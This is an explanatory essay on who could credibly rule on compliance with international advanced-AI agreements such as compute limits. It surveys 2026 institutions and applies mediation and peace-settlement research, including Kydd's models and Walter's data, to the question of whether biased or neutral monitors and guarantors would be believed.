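# Who can credibly adjudicate compliance with international agreements on advanced AI

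## What would an adjudicator of an AI agreement decide, and does one exist?

An international agreement on advanced AI is a set of promises between states, called its parties, about how they and the companies under their laws will build or use the most capable AI systems. One promise that often comes up is a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre.

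When one party to an AI agreement suspects another of cheating, an adjudicator decides, under a stated procedure, whether that party has broken the agreement. This formal decision is called a compliance finding. Within a country, police, prosecutors and courts share this work and can compel people to cooperate, but hardly anyone has that power over states. Inspectors can usually enter a country only if its government lets them in, and a court can usually hear a case between states only if both governments have accepted its authority. The parties therefore have to design their adjudicator in advance, and they need some reason to believe its findings.

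### Four jobs in one accusation

In a hypothetical dispute, States A and B and some thirty others have agreed that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that every party will declare its large data centres. A accuses B of training a model above the limit in a data centre that B never declared. Four separate jobs would have to be done before B could be penalised.

Someone has to gather the facts, which is called monitoring. State A has its own satellites and signals interception, known in arms control as national technical means. Its analysts use these to estimate that a building in State B has drawn 50 megawatts for 100 days. If B admits inspectors, they could count the chips and copy the operating logs.

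Somebody then has to judge what the facts show, which is verification. The same power reading can fit either a breach or compliance. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, 50 megawatts runs about 35,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the building performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and B is over the limit. If the software keeps the chips a little less busy, at 3 × 10^14 a second, the total is 9 × 10^25 and B is under it. Both totals assume that the whole building worked on a single training run, but B says that it was answering customers' queries for a cloud company.

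Declaring a violation is a further step, because it applies a rule and commits whoever declares it. The body would need to know whether two stages of 6 × 10^25 each count together if B used them to train one model, how sure it must be, and whether B gets a vote. There are also two charges, and failing to declare a data centre is much easier to prove than the charge about the training run. The body could find B in violation on the first and leave the second open, which would disappoint A but might still be the right decision.

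The last job is imposing consequences. The other parties might stop selling chips to B, or A might announce that it no longer considers itself bound by the limit.

Several bodies could share this work, and a state may accept someone for one job but not for another. B might let engineers from A count chips under escort but never let A's government vote on what the count means.

### When is a finding credible?

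A body that rules on the dispute is credible if it can find out what happened, has reason to report it truthfully, and issues findings that change what states do. A panel of eminent scientists with no right to enter B's data centre lacks the access it needs, however honest its members are. A's intelligence service may know exactly what happened, but it has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on that motive. Suppose the other parties put the chance that B cheated at 20 per cent before anyone speaks. They also think that A, which would be glad to see B's AI programme stopped, would accuse B 95 times in 100 if B had cheated and 60 times in 100 if it had not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

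(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28.

A's accusation has raised listeners' estimate of the chance that the accused cheated from 20 per cent to 28. If the accusation came instead from a body that catches cheats equally often but accuses the innocent only 5 times in 100, the same formula would give 83 per cent. The whole difference comes from what listeners believe about each accuser's rate of false alarms.

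Even a well-informed and honest finding can have no effect. It changes conduct if it triggers penalties the parties agreed on beforehand, or if it gives a hesitant government a justification for acting. A finding that clears B can matter just as much, because it takes away A's excuse for leaving the agreement.

The adjudicator has to convince several audiences that want different things. The accuser is hardest to satisfy when the body clears the accused. If the accuser thinks the inspectors missed a second site, it will start a secret training run of its own, so it cares mostly about the inspectors' access.

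B, on the other hand, usually knows already whether it cheated. Before it signs anything, it wants to know whether an honest record will earn a clean finding, and whether the inspectors will carry its commercial and military secrets home to A. (B's government may in fact not know, if a private company did the training. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for up to 30 days' government access to leading models before release, but only for developers who volunteer, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report.)

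The other parties are being asked to give up trade with B, but they have neither A's satellites nor B's records. They need either evidence they can examine themselves or a procedure they accepted before they knew the outcome. A may be least willing to share that kind of evidence, because publishing an intercept reveals to B how A got it.

### What exists in December 2026

Nobody today has a mandate to settle the dispute between A and B. No known international agreement in force limits how large a model a state or company may train, so B would have broken no rule. Some draft agreements would create both such a limit and an adjudicator, but no state has adopted any of them.

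The conduct of the United States and China matters most. They hold roughly 75 and 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures from a UN panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, though the one-page Chinese statement gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

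Such a channel would be useful because A could put its accusation to B within the hour. But through it A would learn only what B chose to disclose. No third party would take part, so each government could declare a violation only on its own behalf.

The dialogue was due to take place in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

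After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. The only account of it is his, from a television interview, and his wording is open to dispute. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing human involvement in "any military decisions", then no autonomy for "major military actions", and later no "major military operation" without a human. An autonomous drone that destroys one truck would breach the understanding on the broadest of these readings and probably not on the others. Bessent did not name anyone who would decide which reading applies.

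Some people think the US-China talks on AI are better off without an adjudicator. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two governments should swap best practices rather than seek a binding treaty or even shared norms. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each side takes the precautions it thinks wise, whatever the other does. The paper's example is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's restraint depended on the other's, so neither needed to detect violations by the other. MacCarthy and Schonander also present the opposing view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place some constraints on both countries'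 AI development.

The case for parallel action seems right for risks that each government would want to reduce anyway, such as a terrorist group getting help with a biological weapon, and an adjudicator would add little there. But under a compute threshold, each government gives up something valuable and does so only because the other does too. Each therefore needs to know whether the other has kept its word.

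China has meanwhile founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has a treaty, a council and a headquarters. Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and many African and Asian states among the other founders. The United States did not sign. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to the broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026).

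The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily 北京日报, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members (Yicai 第一财经, 2026). The organisation then still needed two more ratifications to begin work.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, describes two organs, a council and a secretariat. Any council decision that B had cheated would need consensus or, if every effort at consensus failed, the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. With 38 members, that means at least 26 must attend and, if 26 attend and all vote, 18 must be in favour. With only three members, two could meet and both would have to agree.

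So 18 governments could in principle pass a resolution against B. But they could not cite a limit on training, because the functions Magliveras lists all concern civilian AI, such as matching suppliers with users, building skills and coordinating technical standards. He mentions no inspectors or dispute procedure, but he skips several articles, including 11 to 14, so there could still be a dispute clause. He thinks the organisation could later produce binding principles without a new treaty. If it did, A would scrutinise who runs and funds it. China proposed the organisation and hosts it, and the council may accept money from outside governments, companies and individuals as long as this does not distort the organisation's purposes.

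The United Nations has the wider membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works alongside it. Tanner and colleagues write that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. That decision probably helps the panel's reputation for honesty. But the panel assesses the state of AI in general and does not examine how particular countries behave. Neither it nor the Dialogue could declare a violation, and both have short mandates, with three years for the panel and, at present, one more session for the Dialogue.

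The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the treaty sets no upper limit on the AI systems anyone may build.

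The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state. The United States has signed the convention, but China has not.

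Even if the convention were in force, it would not give A a judge. Articles 23 and 29 provide for a conference of the parties that can help disputing states reach a friendly settlement, and otherwise leave them to negotiate or choose another peaceful means. The parties' duties regarding private companies, which train most of the largest models, also differ. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". Anyone ruling on a company's training run would first have to check which declaration the company's home state had made.

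Technical skill does exist, but within governments that would themselves be parties. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Tanner and colleagues report. An international network of such institutes has run since November 2024, but its initial members did not include China, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. A new adjudicator would have to borrow or hire many of its experts from these institutes and the companies they test, and B would want to know which government or company each expert came from.

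## Why might a biased third party be believed when a neutral one is not?

Hiring experts with no ties to either side would address B's worry about where they come from, but in one common situation it makes the body less believable. *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, presents a game-theoretic model in which a listener trusts a mediator's warning only if the mediator is partly on the listener's side. The central worry is that someone who badly wants a deal to hold has a reason to say whatever will hold it. Kydd wrote about mediators trying to avert wars, so applying his model to an AI agreement is an inference, but this worry carries over easily.

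### Kydd's model

Two players divide something worth 1. Player 1 holds a share s and would rather keep it than fight. Player 2 may be willing to fight for more, but only player 2 knows whether it is. In the 1982 Falklands crisis, player 1 was Argentina, which had just seized the islands, and player 2 was Britain.

Player 1 proposes to keep x and leave 1 − x to player 2. If player 2 accepts, each gets that share. If player 2 refuses, they fight, and on average player 1 gets p − c₁ and player 2 gets 1 − p − c₂, where p is player 1's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the losses each player suffers from fighting, whoever wins. Player 1 does not know c₂, only that it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and k.

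Before player 1 makes its offer, the mediator gets a signal that player 2's costs of fighting are either high, in which case player 2 will probably accept the status quo, or low, in which case it will probably fight unless it gets a concession. The signal is wrong with a known probability below one half. The mediator then reports the signal to player 1, truthfully or not. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it, and it has no effect unless the listener believes it.

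The mediator's payoff is βx if the players settle and βp − c_m if they fight, where β measures its bias and c_m is its loss from a war. A mediator with β = 0 only wants to avoid fighting, while one with β = 1 values player 1's share as much as player 1 does.

For his diagrams, Kydd uses p = 0.4, s = 0.6 and k = 0.4, with a 40 per cent chance that the signal is wrong and war costs of 0.3 for both player 1 and the mediator. Under his formulas, player 1 then keeps 0.50 if it believes player 2 is weak and about 0.42 if it believes player 2 is resolved.

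Suppose the mediator receives a signal that player 2 is weak. If the mediator reports this truthfully, player 1 demands more and the chance of a fight is 20 per cent. If the mediator falsely warns that player 2 will fight, player 1 concedes more and the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A neutral mediator (β = 0) that loses 0.3 if there is a fight therefore expects to lose 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 by telling the truth and about 0.01 by lying, so it lies. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

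A mediator can do better by telling the truth if it dislikes seeing player 1 concede more than necessary. If β is the strength of this bias, telling the truth gives the mediator a payoff of 0.48β − 0.06 and lying gives it about 0.416β − 0.01, so it tells the truth when β is above roughly 0.78. With these numbers, a mediator with β above about 1.38 dislikes concessions so much that it would hide a real danger from player 1. Both limits depend on the assumptions, but the lower one stays above zero wherever the mediator's message could change player 1's offer.

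Kydd's two cases are memorable, though I would not lean on them as heavily as on the model.

During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig admitted that he sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if he had thought the British were bluffing.

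NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks over Kosovo when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade in June 1999. The Russians told President Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd argues that Milošević could believe this warning because Russia was known to favour Serbia and would have told him if NATO had been likely to back down.

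Haig, however, favoured the other side rather than being neutral, so the contrast shows only that people trust a warning from a friend more than one from an enemy's friend. Kydd also cites a rival reading of the Kosovo case by Andrew Stigler, who argued that Russia's preferences were no longer aligned with Milošević's and that the invasion threat was not important. The argument against neutral mediators therefore depends on the model.

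Kydd also explains that useful mediators are rare because they must favour the listener and yet know something about the opponent that the listener does not. Haig could judge British resolve because of his long association with British officials, which probably also made him sympathetic to them. A's closest allies might have the reverse problem in an AI dispute, since A would trust them but they might know little about B's data centres that A did not already know.

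### Why a guarantor needs a stake

Even a party that believes the facts may doubt that anyone will act on them. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) traced the failure of many peace talks to a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Rebels who make peace must eventually hand in their weapons, and then they cannot stop the government from breaking its promises. The rebels foresee this and keep fighting, even if the two sides have settled every issue.

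Walter finds the obvious solutions inadequate. Disarming in stages only postpones the danger, because an opponent can wait to attack until a group can no longer defend itself. A plan that is 95 per cent safe may still be unacceptable if the other 5 per cent means annihilation. New joint institutions offer little reassurance, since former officials and former rebels will staff them.

An outside guarantor can solve the problem by ensuring that either side would lose more than it gained by cheating. Walter says the guarantor's promise is credible only if it has a self-interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a way to show resolve, such as stationing troops where an attack would hit them. The self-interest might come from investments, an alliance or old colonial ties, all of which can also make a guarantor partial.

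States can usually sign agreements more easily than rebels can, as Walter points out, because they keep their armies and borders afterward. If state A finds that state B has exceeded a compute threshold, A can restart its own training. A resembles a disarmed rebel group only if B could gain an insurmountable lead before A noticed.

The peace researcher Isak Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, adds a reason why biased mediators secure guarantees in the first place. A neutral mediator comes mainly to end the war and has an incentive to hurry the parties to a signature. A biased one wants to know what will happen to its protégé afterwards, so it holds out for power-sharing or security guarantees. It may also use its influence to get costly concessions from its own side. (The next section takes up his statistical evidence.)

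Bias can also reassure the side that fears exploitation. In *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), Svensson argues that governments hesitate to give rebels recognition and power because the rebels may misuse them. Rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator who favours the government.

Together, these arguments explain why a guarantor would act when its protégé is the victim, but they give much less reason to expect action when the protégé is the cheat. A's ally might impose sanctions over B's hidden data centre and overlook one of A's. Svensson's point about influence partly addresses this problem, since a guarantor can sometimes make its own side comply if it wants to.

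### A hypothetical monitor for A and B

Before any guarantor can act, someone has to tell it who cheated. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is secretly training above the limit. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to A if B complies and −3 if B is cheating, while leaving is worth 0. If q is the chance that B is cheating, staying is worth

(1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q,

so A leaves once q exceeds 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, it is about to go. A monitor has inspected B's sites and knows the truth, but A has only the monitor's word.

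A monitor that wants nothing except the agreement's survival says "compliant" whatever it finds. A knows this, so the report tells it nothing:

(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

A monitor that cares only about the agreement's survival will say "compliant" whether or not B is cheating. Its report therefore leaves A's belief that B is cheating at 40 per cent, and A leaves the agreement even if B is innocent. A monitor that shares A's losses from cheating says "compliant" only when it is true, so that report lowers A's belief to zero and A stays. The agreement survives 60 per cent of the time with this biased monitor and never survives with the neutral one.

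The partial monitor may still care about the agreement for its own sake. If it values the agreement's survival at 1 and gives A's gains and losses a weight w, it values keeping quiet about cheating at 1 − 3w. It will therefore report the cheating if w is above one third.

An honest monitor that misses half of all cheats still achieves more than one with perfect access but no reason to be honest. After the honest monitor reports "compliant", A puts the probability of cheating at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or exactly 25 per cent, which is just low enough for A to stay.

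B has reason to discount the same monitor's accusations. Suppose B's government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company on its territory has broken the limit, and would stop the project if it thought the chance was above 50 per cent. The monitor accuses the company. But stopping the project would help A compete with B, so a monitor that shares A's interests would make the accusation whether or not the company had broken the limit. B's estimate therefore stays at 20 per cent and the project continues, even though the accusation may well be true, as Haig's warning was.

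Publishing the accusation against B also makes it less credible to A. If publication might lead to a chip embargo on B, the monitor could gain more from a false accusation than A would lose by leaving a working agreement. A should then trust a private warning more than a public one.

Kydd mentions an older argument by Randall Calvert that advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. A monitor friendly to A is therefore persuasive when it clears B, and a monitor friendly to B is persuasive when it accuses B. No monitor that leans one way can be persuasive in both roles.

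### Neutral about what?

Kydd wrote one of the best replies to his own 2003 article. That article was about whether an opponent would fight. His later draft, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), is about whether an opponent can be trusted to keep a deal, which is much closer to a compliance question. In the draft's model, two players can each cooperate or defect, and a mediator privately tells each whether the other seems trustworthy.

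The mediator gets a reward ρ if both players cooperate, 0 if both defect, β₁ if player 1 exploits player 2, and β₂ if player 2 exploits player 1. In a single round, it can be honest with both players only if β₁ and β₂ are both negative, meaning it prefers mutual defection to either player being exploited. If it favours player 1, so that β₁ is positive and β₂ is not, it can be honest with player 1 about player 2 but will always urge player 2 to cooperate. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, it vouches for both players, and neither believes it.

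So the bias that made a mediator credible in the first model makes it not credible here, and a mediator that cares only about peace is not credible in either. In the published version, Kydd (2006), a credible trust-builder must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict.

Suppose the monitor in the AI example loses 3 if either A or B gets away with cheating, gains 1 if both comply, and gets 0 if the agreement ends. It favours neither state, yet it would report cheating by either one to the other, because it would rather see the agreement end than let the cheating continue. An impartial body can therefore be credible if it minds violations more than losing the agreement. That may be hard to arrange for an organisation that would lose its funding if the treaty ended.

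Much of the remaining dispute comes from different definitions of impartiality. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) found that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones, but it calls a mediator impartial if its preferred outcome lies between the two settlements under discussion. Such a mediator has views about the outcome, unlike Kydd's unbiased mediator.

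In 2003, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modelled war as a series of battles in which each side has its own view of its chances and thinks the other side's is wrong. They reached a different result, that a mediator that favours one side is not credible about who is stronger. As Kydd points out, their biased mediator does not mind the cost of war, so they did not test the kind of biased mediator that his first model recommends. In all three models, a mediator that only wants peace is ineffective.

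A mediator's concern for its reputation can make up for the wrong preferences. In the repeated version of Kydd's trust model, the players never again hire a mediator who vouched for someone who then defected. This can keep a mildly biased or indifferent mediator honest if it values future work enough. Kydd contrasts President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from a deal and was unlikely to get another such chance, with the UN and the Scandinavian countries, which may mediate repeatedly. On this reasoning, a permanent AI inspectorate should be more believable than a special envoy. It might also become too cautious, because a mediator in the model can keep its job by never vouching for anyone.

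How much bias is acceptable depends on the third party's task. *Biased Mediation*, an undated paper, finds that when the sides know little about each other, they will accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and that such a mediator can promote peace as well as an unbiased one. Strong bias may help when the task is enforcement. Katja Favretto, who modelled powerful mediators able to use force, argued that it leaves less doubt that the mediator will fight for its side. If both arguments are right, a state that makes a convincing guarantor may be too biased to monitor compliance.

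### Where the information comes from

Kydd's mediator receives its signal without relying on the disputants. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, study a mediator that must get its information from them. In their example, country 2's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.5, and country 1 will offer 0.4 more if it believes country 2's cost is 0.1. If the cost is actually 0.5, country 2 therefore has the same reason to lie to a credible mediator as to country 1. It would be willing to tell the truth to a mediator nobody believes, but its report would then have no effect.

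Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator can achieve nothing that the two sides could not achieve by talking directly, provided that the uncertainty is about the costs of war and each side remains free to reject a settlement and fight. This holds for a mediator with any bias and for any procedure of passing messages.

An AI monitor that relied on B's unchecked declarations would face much the same problem. But Fey and Ramsay make an exception for information that an outsider can gather independently, such as satellite images, and for monitoring conduct that would otherwise stay hidden. Their example is Robert Gates, who shared American intelligence and war-gaming results with India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Training a model above the limit is a form of conduct, so inspectors with real access could learn whether B had done it without relying on what B chose to tell them.

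Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, changes a different assumption by having the mediator commit in advance to a known rule for turning what it hears into a recommendation. The listener can then trust the mediator to follow the rule, and for most values in the model it makes no difference which side the mediator favours. An AI monitor might promise to report a breach whenever the computation recorded in the operating logs exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Salamanca assumes that the mediator keeps to its rule, but A and B would want a way to check that the monitor does.

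Evidence that others can check would give a biased monitor a reason to tell the truth. Suppose a monitor cares only about survival and would lie to keep A in the agreement. It gains 1 if the lie holds and loses future work worth 4 if the lie is exposed. If the chance of exposure is r, the expected payoff from lying is (1 − r) − 4r, which is negative when r is above 20 per cent. A can then believe the monitor without rechecking every log or knowing what it secretly wants. B also benefits, because it can show other governments the same logs to rebut a false accusation.

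The monitor's motives would still matter wherever it has discretion, including over which sites to visit and which logs to release. A monitor that favoured A could publish only authentic records and still mislead, by inspecting B's data centres every month and A's once a year.

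## What do the statistics on peace settlements show about bias?

Kydd's models and rival models make conflicting predictions about biased mediators, and political scientists have tried to settle the matter with data on how past disputes ended. Most of the data come from civil wars. Fewer studies cover disputes between states, which are closer to the quarrel between A and B. None of these studies examines a body that ruled on whether a state had cheated on a treaty, so they apply to AI agreements only by analogy.

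### Guarantors and peacekeepers

Walter tested her theory of guarantees on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as a success only if the sides had really bargained over it and the peace held for at least five years. She rated a guarantee weak if a foreign leader or envoy publicly promised to intervene should the treaty break down, moderate if the guarantor sent at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it sent at least 10,000.

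All six settlements with a guarantee held. Of the 35 wars without one, 33 ended in outright victory for one side. The correlation between having a guarantee and settling successfully was 0.84, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation for having a mediator was only 0.26, which chance alone would produce about one time in ten. Four of the eight successful settlements had no mediator. Walter concludes that mediators are only as effective as the guarantees their home states will offer.

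The contrast is less lopsided than 33 out of 35 suggests, because in 24 of those 35 wars the two sides never held serious talks and therefore had no settlement to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with negotiations, guaranteed settlements succeeded in all six cases, and the rest succeeded in two of eleven. The correlation between guarantees and success in those 17 wars is 0.78, so Walter's result holds under the stricter comparison.

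Six cases is a small sample, though. Even if guaranteed settlements held only 60 per cent of the time, all six would hold about 5 times in 100. Walter's coding also somewhat favoured guarantees. She explains in a footnote that she counted massive foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace to the country, so she might not have counted a large intervention that failed. This affects only the two strong guarantees, both in Lebanon, and without them all four remaining guaranteed settlements held.

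The bigger limitation for the question of bias is that Walter did not record which side, if any, each guarantor favoured. Her figures only compare wars that had a guarantor with wars that did not, so A and B could not learn from them whether a biased guarantor would serve better than an impartial one.

Research on peacekeepers has the same gap. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna asked whether peace lasts longer after civil wars when international personnel are present. Governments do not send peacekeepers at random, so she first studied where they go, then tried to control for anything that might affect both the decision to send them and the difficulty of keeping the peace. She concluded that peacekeepers make an important contribution to stability.

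*Interstate Peacekeeping* examines the same question for wars between states. It uses duration analysis, which follows each peace over time and estimates its risk of breaking down. Other things being equal, peace lasted significantly longer when peacekeepers were present.

The UN's record is some evidence against the strongest reading of Walter's argument. UN missions seem to help even though they have no investments or former colonies to protect (the states that vote for them may). Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) accept that UN missions extend peace after civil wars, but point out that earlier work could only compare cases with and without a mission. They use detailed personnel data to argue that the number and type of people sent also matter. If the same is true of inspectors, A and B will have decided rather little by founding an inspectorate, because they would still have to agree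 how many engineers it may send and what those engineers may open.

Peacekeeping also covers several jobs that an AI agreement might give to different bodies. *Window for Peace* (Dwyer, 2017) distinguishes transparency guarantees, under which outsiders monitor and verify compliance, from enforcement guarantees, under which they may use force. An AI inspectorate without an army could offer only transparency guarantees, which have a mixed record. The UN agreed to verify demobilisation in Angola in 1991 and in Mozambique in 1992. Peace lasted more than twenty years in Mozambique, but in Angola nobody carried out the treaty and the war resumed.

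### Mediators with a favourite

Svensson studied mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2003, and measured bias by whether outside mediators had previously supported one side. According to the summary of Svensson's results in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024), mediators who leaned towards the government were particularly good at bringing about settlements, but those who leaned towards the rebels had no effect on whether the sides reached an agreement.

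In his 2009 article, Svensson examined the terms of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Biased mediation led to power-sharing, outside security guarantees and provisions on justice more often than neutral mediation did. Svensson reports that rebel-leaning mediators tended to produce political power-sharing and outside guarantees, while government-leaning ones tended to produce amnesties for the government's side and territorial power-sharing.

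Each kind of mediator thus seems to get the terms that the side it favours would most want. In an AI negotiation, a mediator close to A might hold out for surprise inspections, and one close to B for strict protection of trade secrets. Both provisions could improve the agreement. But this benefit of bias arises while the parties are drafting the rules, and it gives them no reason to want a biased body to apply those rules afterwards.

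Burcu Savun's 2008 research also favoured biased mediators, but she used a different measure. She argued for looking at relative bias, which compares the mediator's relationships with the two sides, rather than at its ties to one side alone. Trade was central to her index. According to Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, she found that close ties made a mediator more credible and more successful.

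The statistical half of *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* favours impartial mediators instead, and finds that mediation works better than other kinds of intervention, including coercion. The second finding is in tension with Walter's findings on civil wars, where mediators hardly mattered and an outsider's willingness to use force seemed decisive.

Part of the trouble may be that these comparisons treat the mediator as a single actor. Menninga notes that almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved several mediators. She calls a team balanced if it includes a friend of each side, and finds that balanced teams were more likely to get an agreement. *Leanings and Dealings* reports a similar pattern among international organisations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004. Organisations whose member states had supported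 both sides did better than those whose members had stayed disinterested.

The parties to an AI agreement could copy this by seating a friend of A and a friend of B on the same panel. Each could reassure its own side, but not the other. In Menninga's data, however, balanced teams had an advantage only when they were small, and balance had unexpected effects on whether the violence stopped. A panel also has a harder task than a mediation team. Mediators can keep adjusting a proposal until both sides accept it, but panel members who disagree about whether B trained an illegal model cannot settle the question by compromise.

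Crescenzi and colleagues studied who offers to mediate, using data on claims over territory, sea areas and rivers in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001. Democracies mediated more often and more successfully. Mediation was also more frequent and more successful when the world had more democracies and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations. The researchers propose that a free press and outside organisations are likely to expose a lying mediator, which gives even a neutral one a reason to be honest.

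That explanation would suit an AI monitor whose logs others can check, but the data cover democracy and shared memberships, not exposed lies. *Who Mediates?*, which covers 1950 to 1990, also found a different pattern. Democracies were not significantly more active as mediators than autocracies. The dominant position of the United States mattered most, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council did most of the mediating.

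The same study found that a mediator's effectiveness did not influence how many mandates it received. This casts doubt on the idea, found in Kydd's repeated model, that the prospect of future work keeps mediators honest. Effectiveness is not the same as honesty, but if governments do not reward success, they may not reliably punish deceit either. The parties to an AI agreement would do better to write a penalty for false reports into the monitor's contract than to rely on the monitor's desire for future work.

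### Third parties who can rule

A state can refuse a mediator's proposal, but it agrees in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision. *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms* (Gent and Shannon, 2011) examined both non-binding and binding methods in disputes over rivers, maritime areas and territory. Biased third parties were more likely to offer good offices, such as carrying messages or providing a place to meet, and less likely to arbitrate. They also dealt with a narrower range of issues at each attempt. Unbiased third parties were more effective, which Gent and Shannon attribute to states using them for the methods with the most potential to end a dispute.

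Biased third parties could settle fewer disputes even if bias did no harm in itself. Suppose that arbitration settles 80 per cent of disputes and good offices settle 30 per cent, whether or not the third party is biased. Unbiased third parties that arbitrate in half of their cases and use good offices in the rest will settle 55 per cent overall. Biased ones that arbitrate in only a tenth of theirs will settle 35 per cent. The 20-point gap comes entirely from how often each group arbitrates.

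This does not mean that A and B could let a biased body rule on compliance without losing anything. States presumably kept those third parties away from arbitration because they were biased. B might let A's ally carry messages, which B can ignore, but refuse to let that ally vote on whether B has cheated.

Binding decisions seem worth having if the parties will accept them. Gent and Shannon's companion article, *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management* (2011), cites considerable evidence that arbitration and adjudication are highly effective at ending conflicts, but adds that states rarely choose them. Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, argue that legal rulings make governments more willing to accept lopsided concessions. A ruling helps with commitment problems and gives leaders political cover, because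 they can blame the judges. Mediation does both less well, and is especially weak on commitment problems. B's government might close a data centre on a tribunal's order even if it could never be seen giving in to A.

However, according to *Bargaining Power and the Arbitration and Adjudication of Territorial Claims*, states seek and obey such rulings only when they expect the decision to reflect the balance of power between them. If so, binding methods succeed partly because of which cases states choose to submit. A case that a weaker state might win against a much stronger one may never reach a tribunal.

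### Who gets which cases

All of this research faces the same difficulty, which is that third parties and disputants choose each other. Suppose that neutral mediators are better at both easy and hard disputes, settling 80 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, while biased mediators settle 70 and 30 per cent. If neutral mediators take 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones, and biased mediators take 80 easy and 20 hard, the neutral group settles 48 of its 100 cases and the biased group settles 62. A researcher who could not tell easy cases from hard ones would conclude that bias helps.

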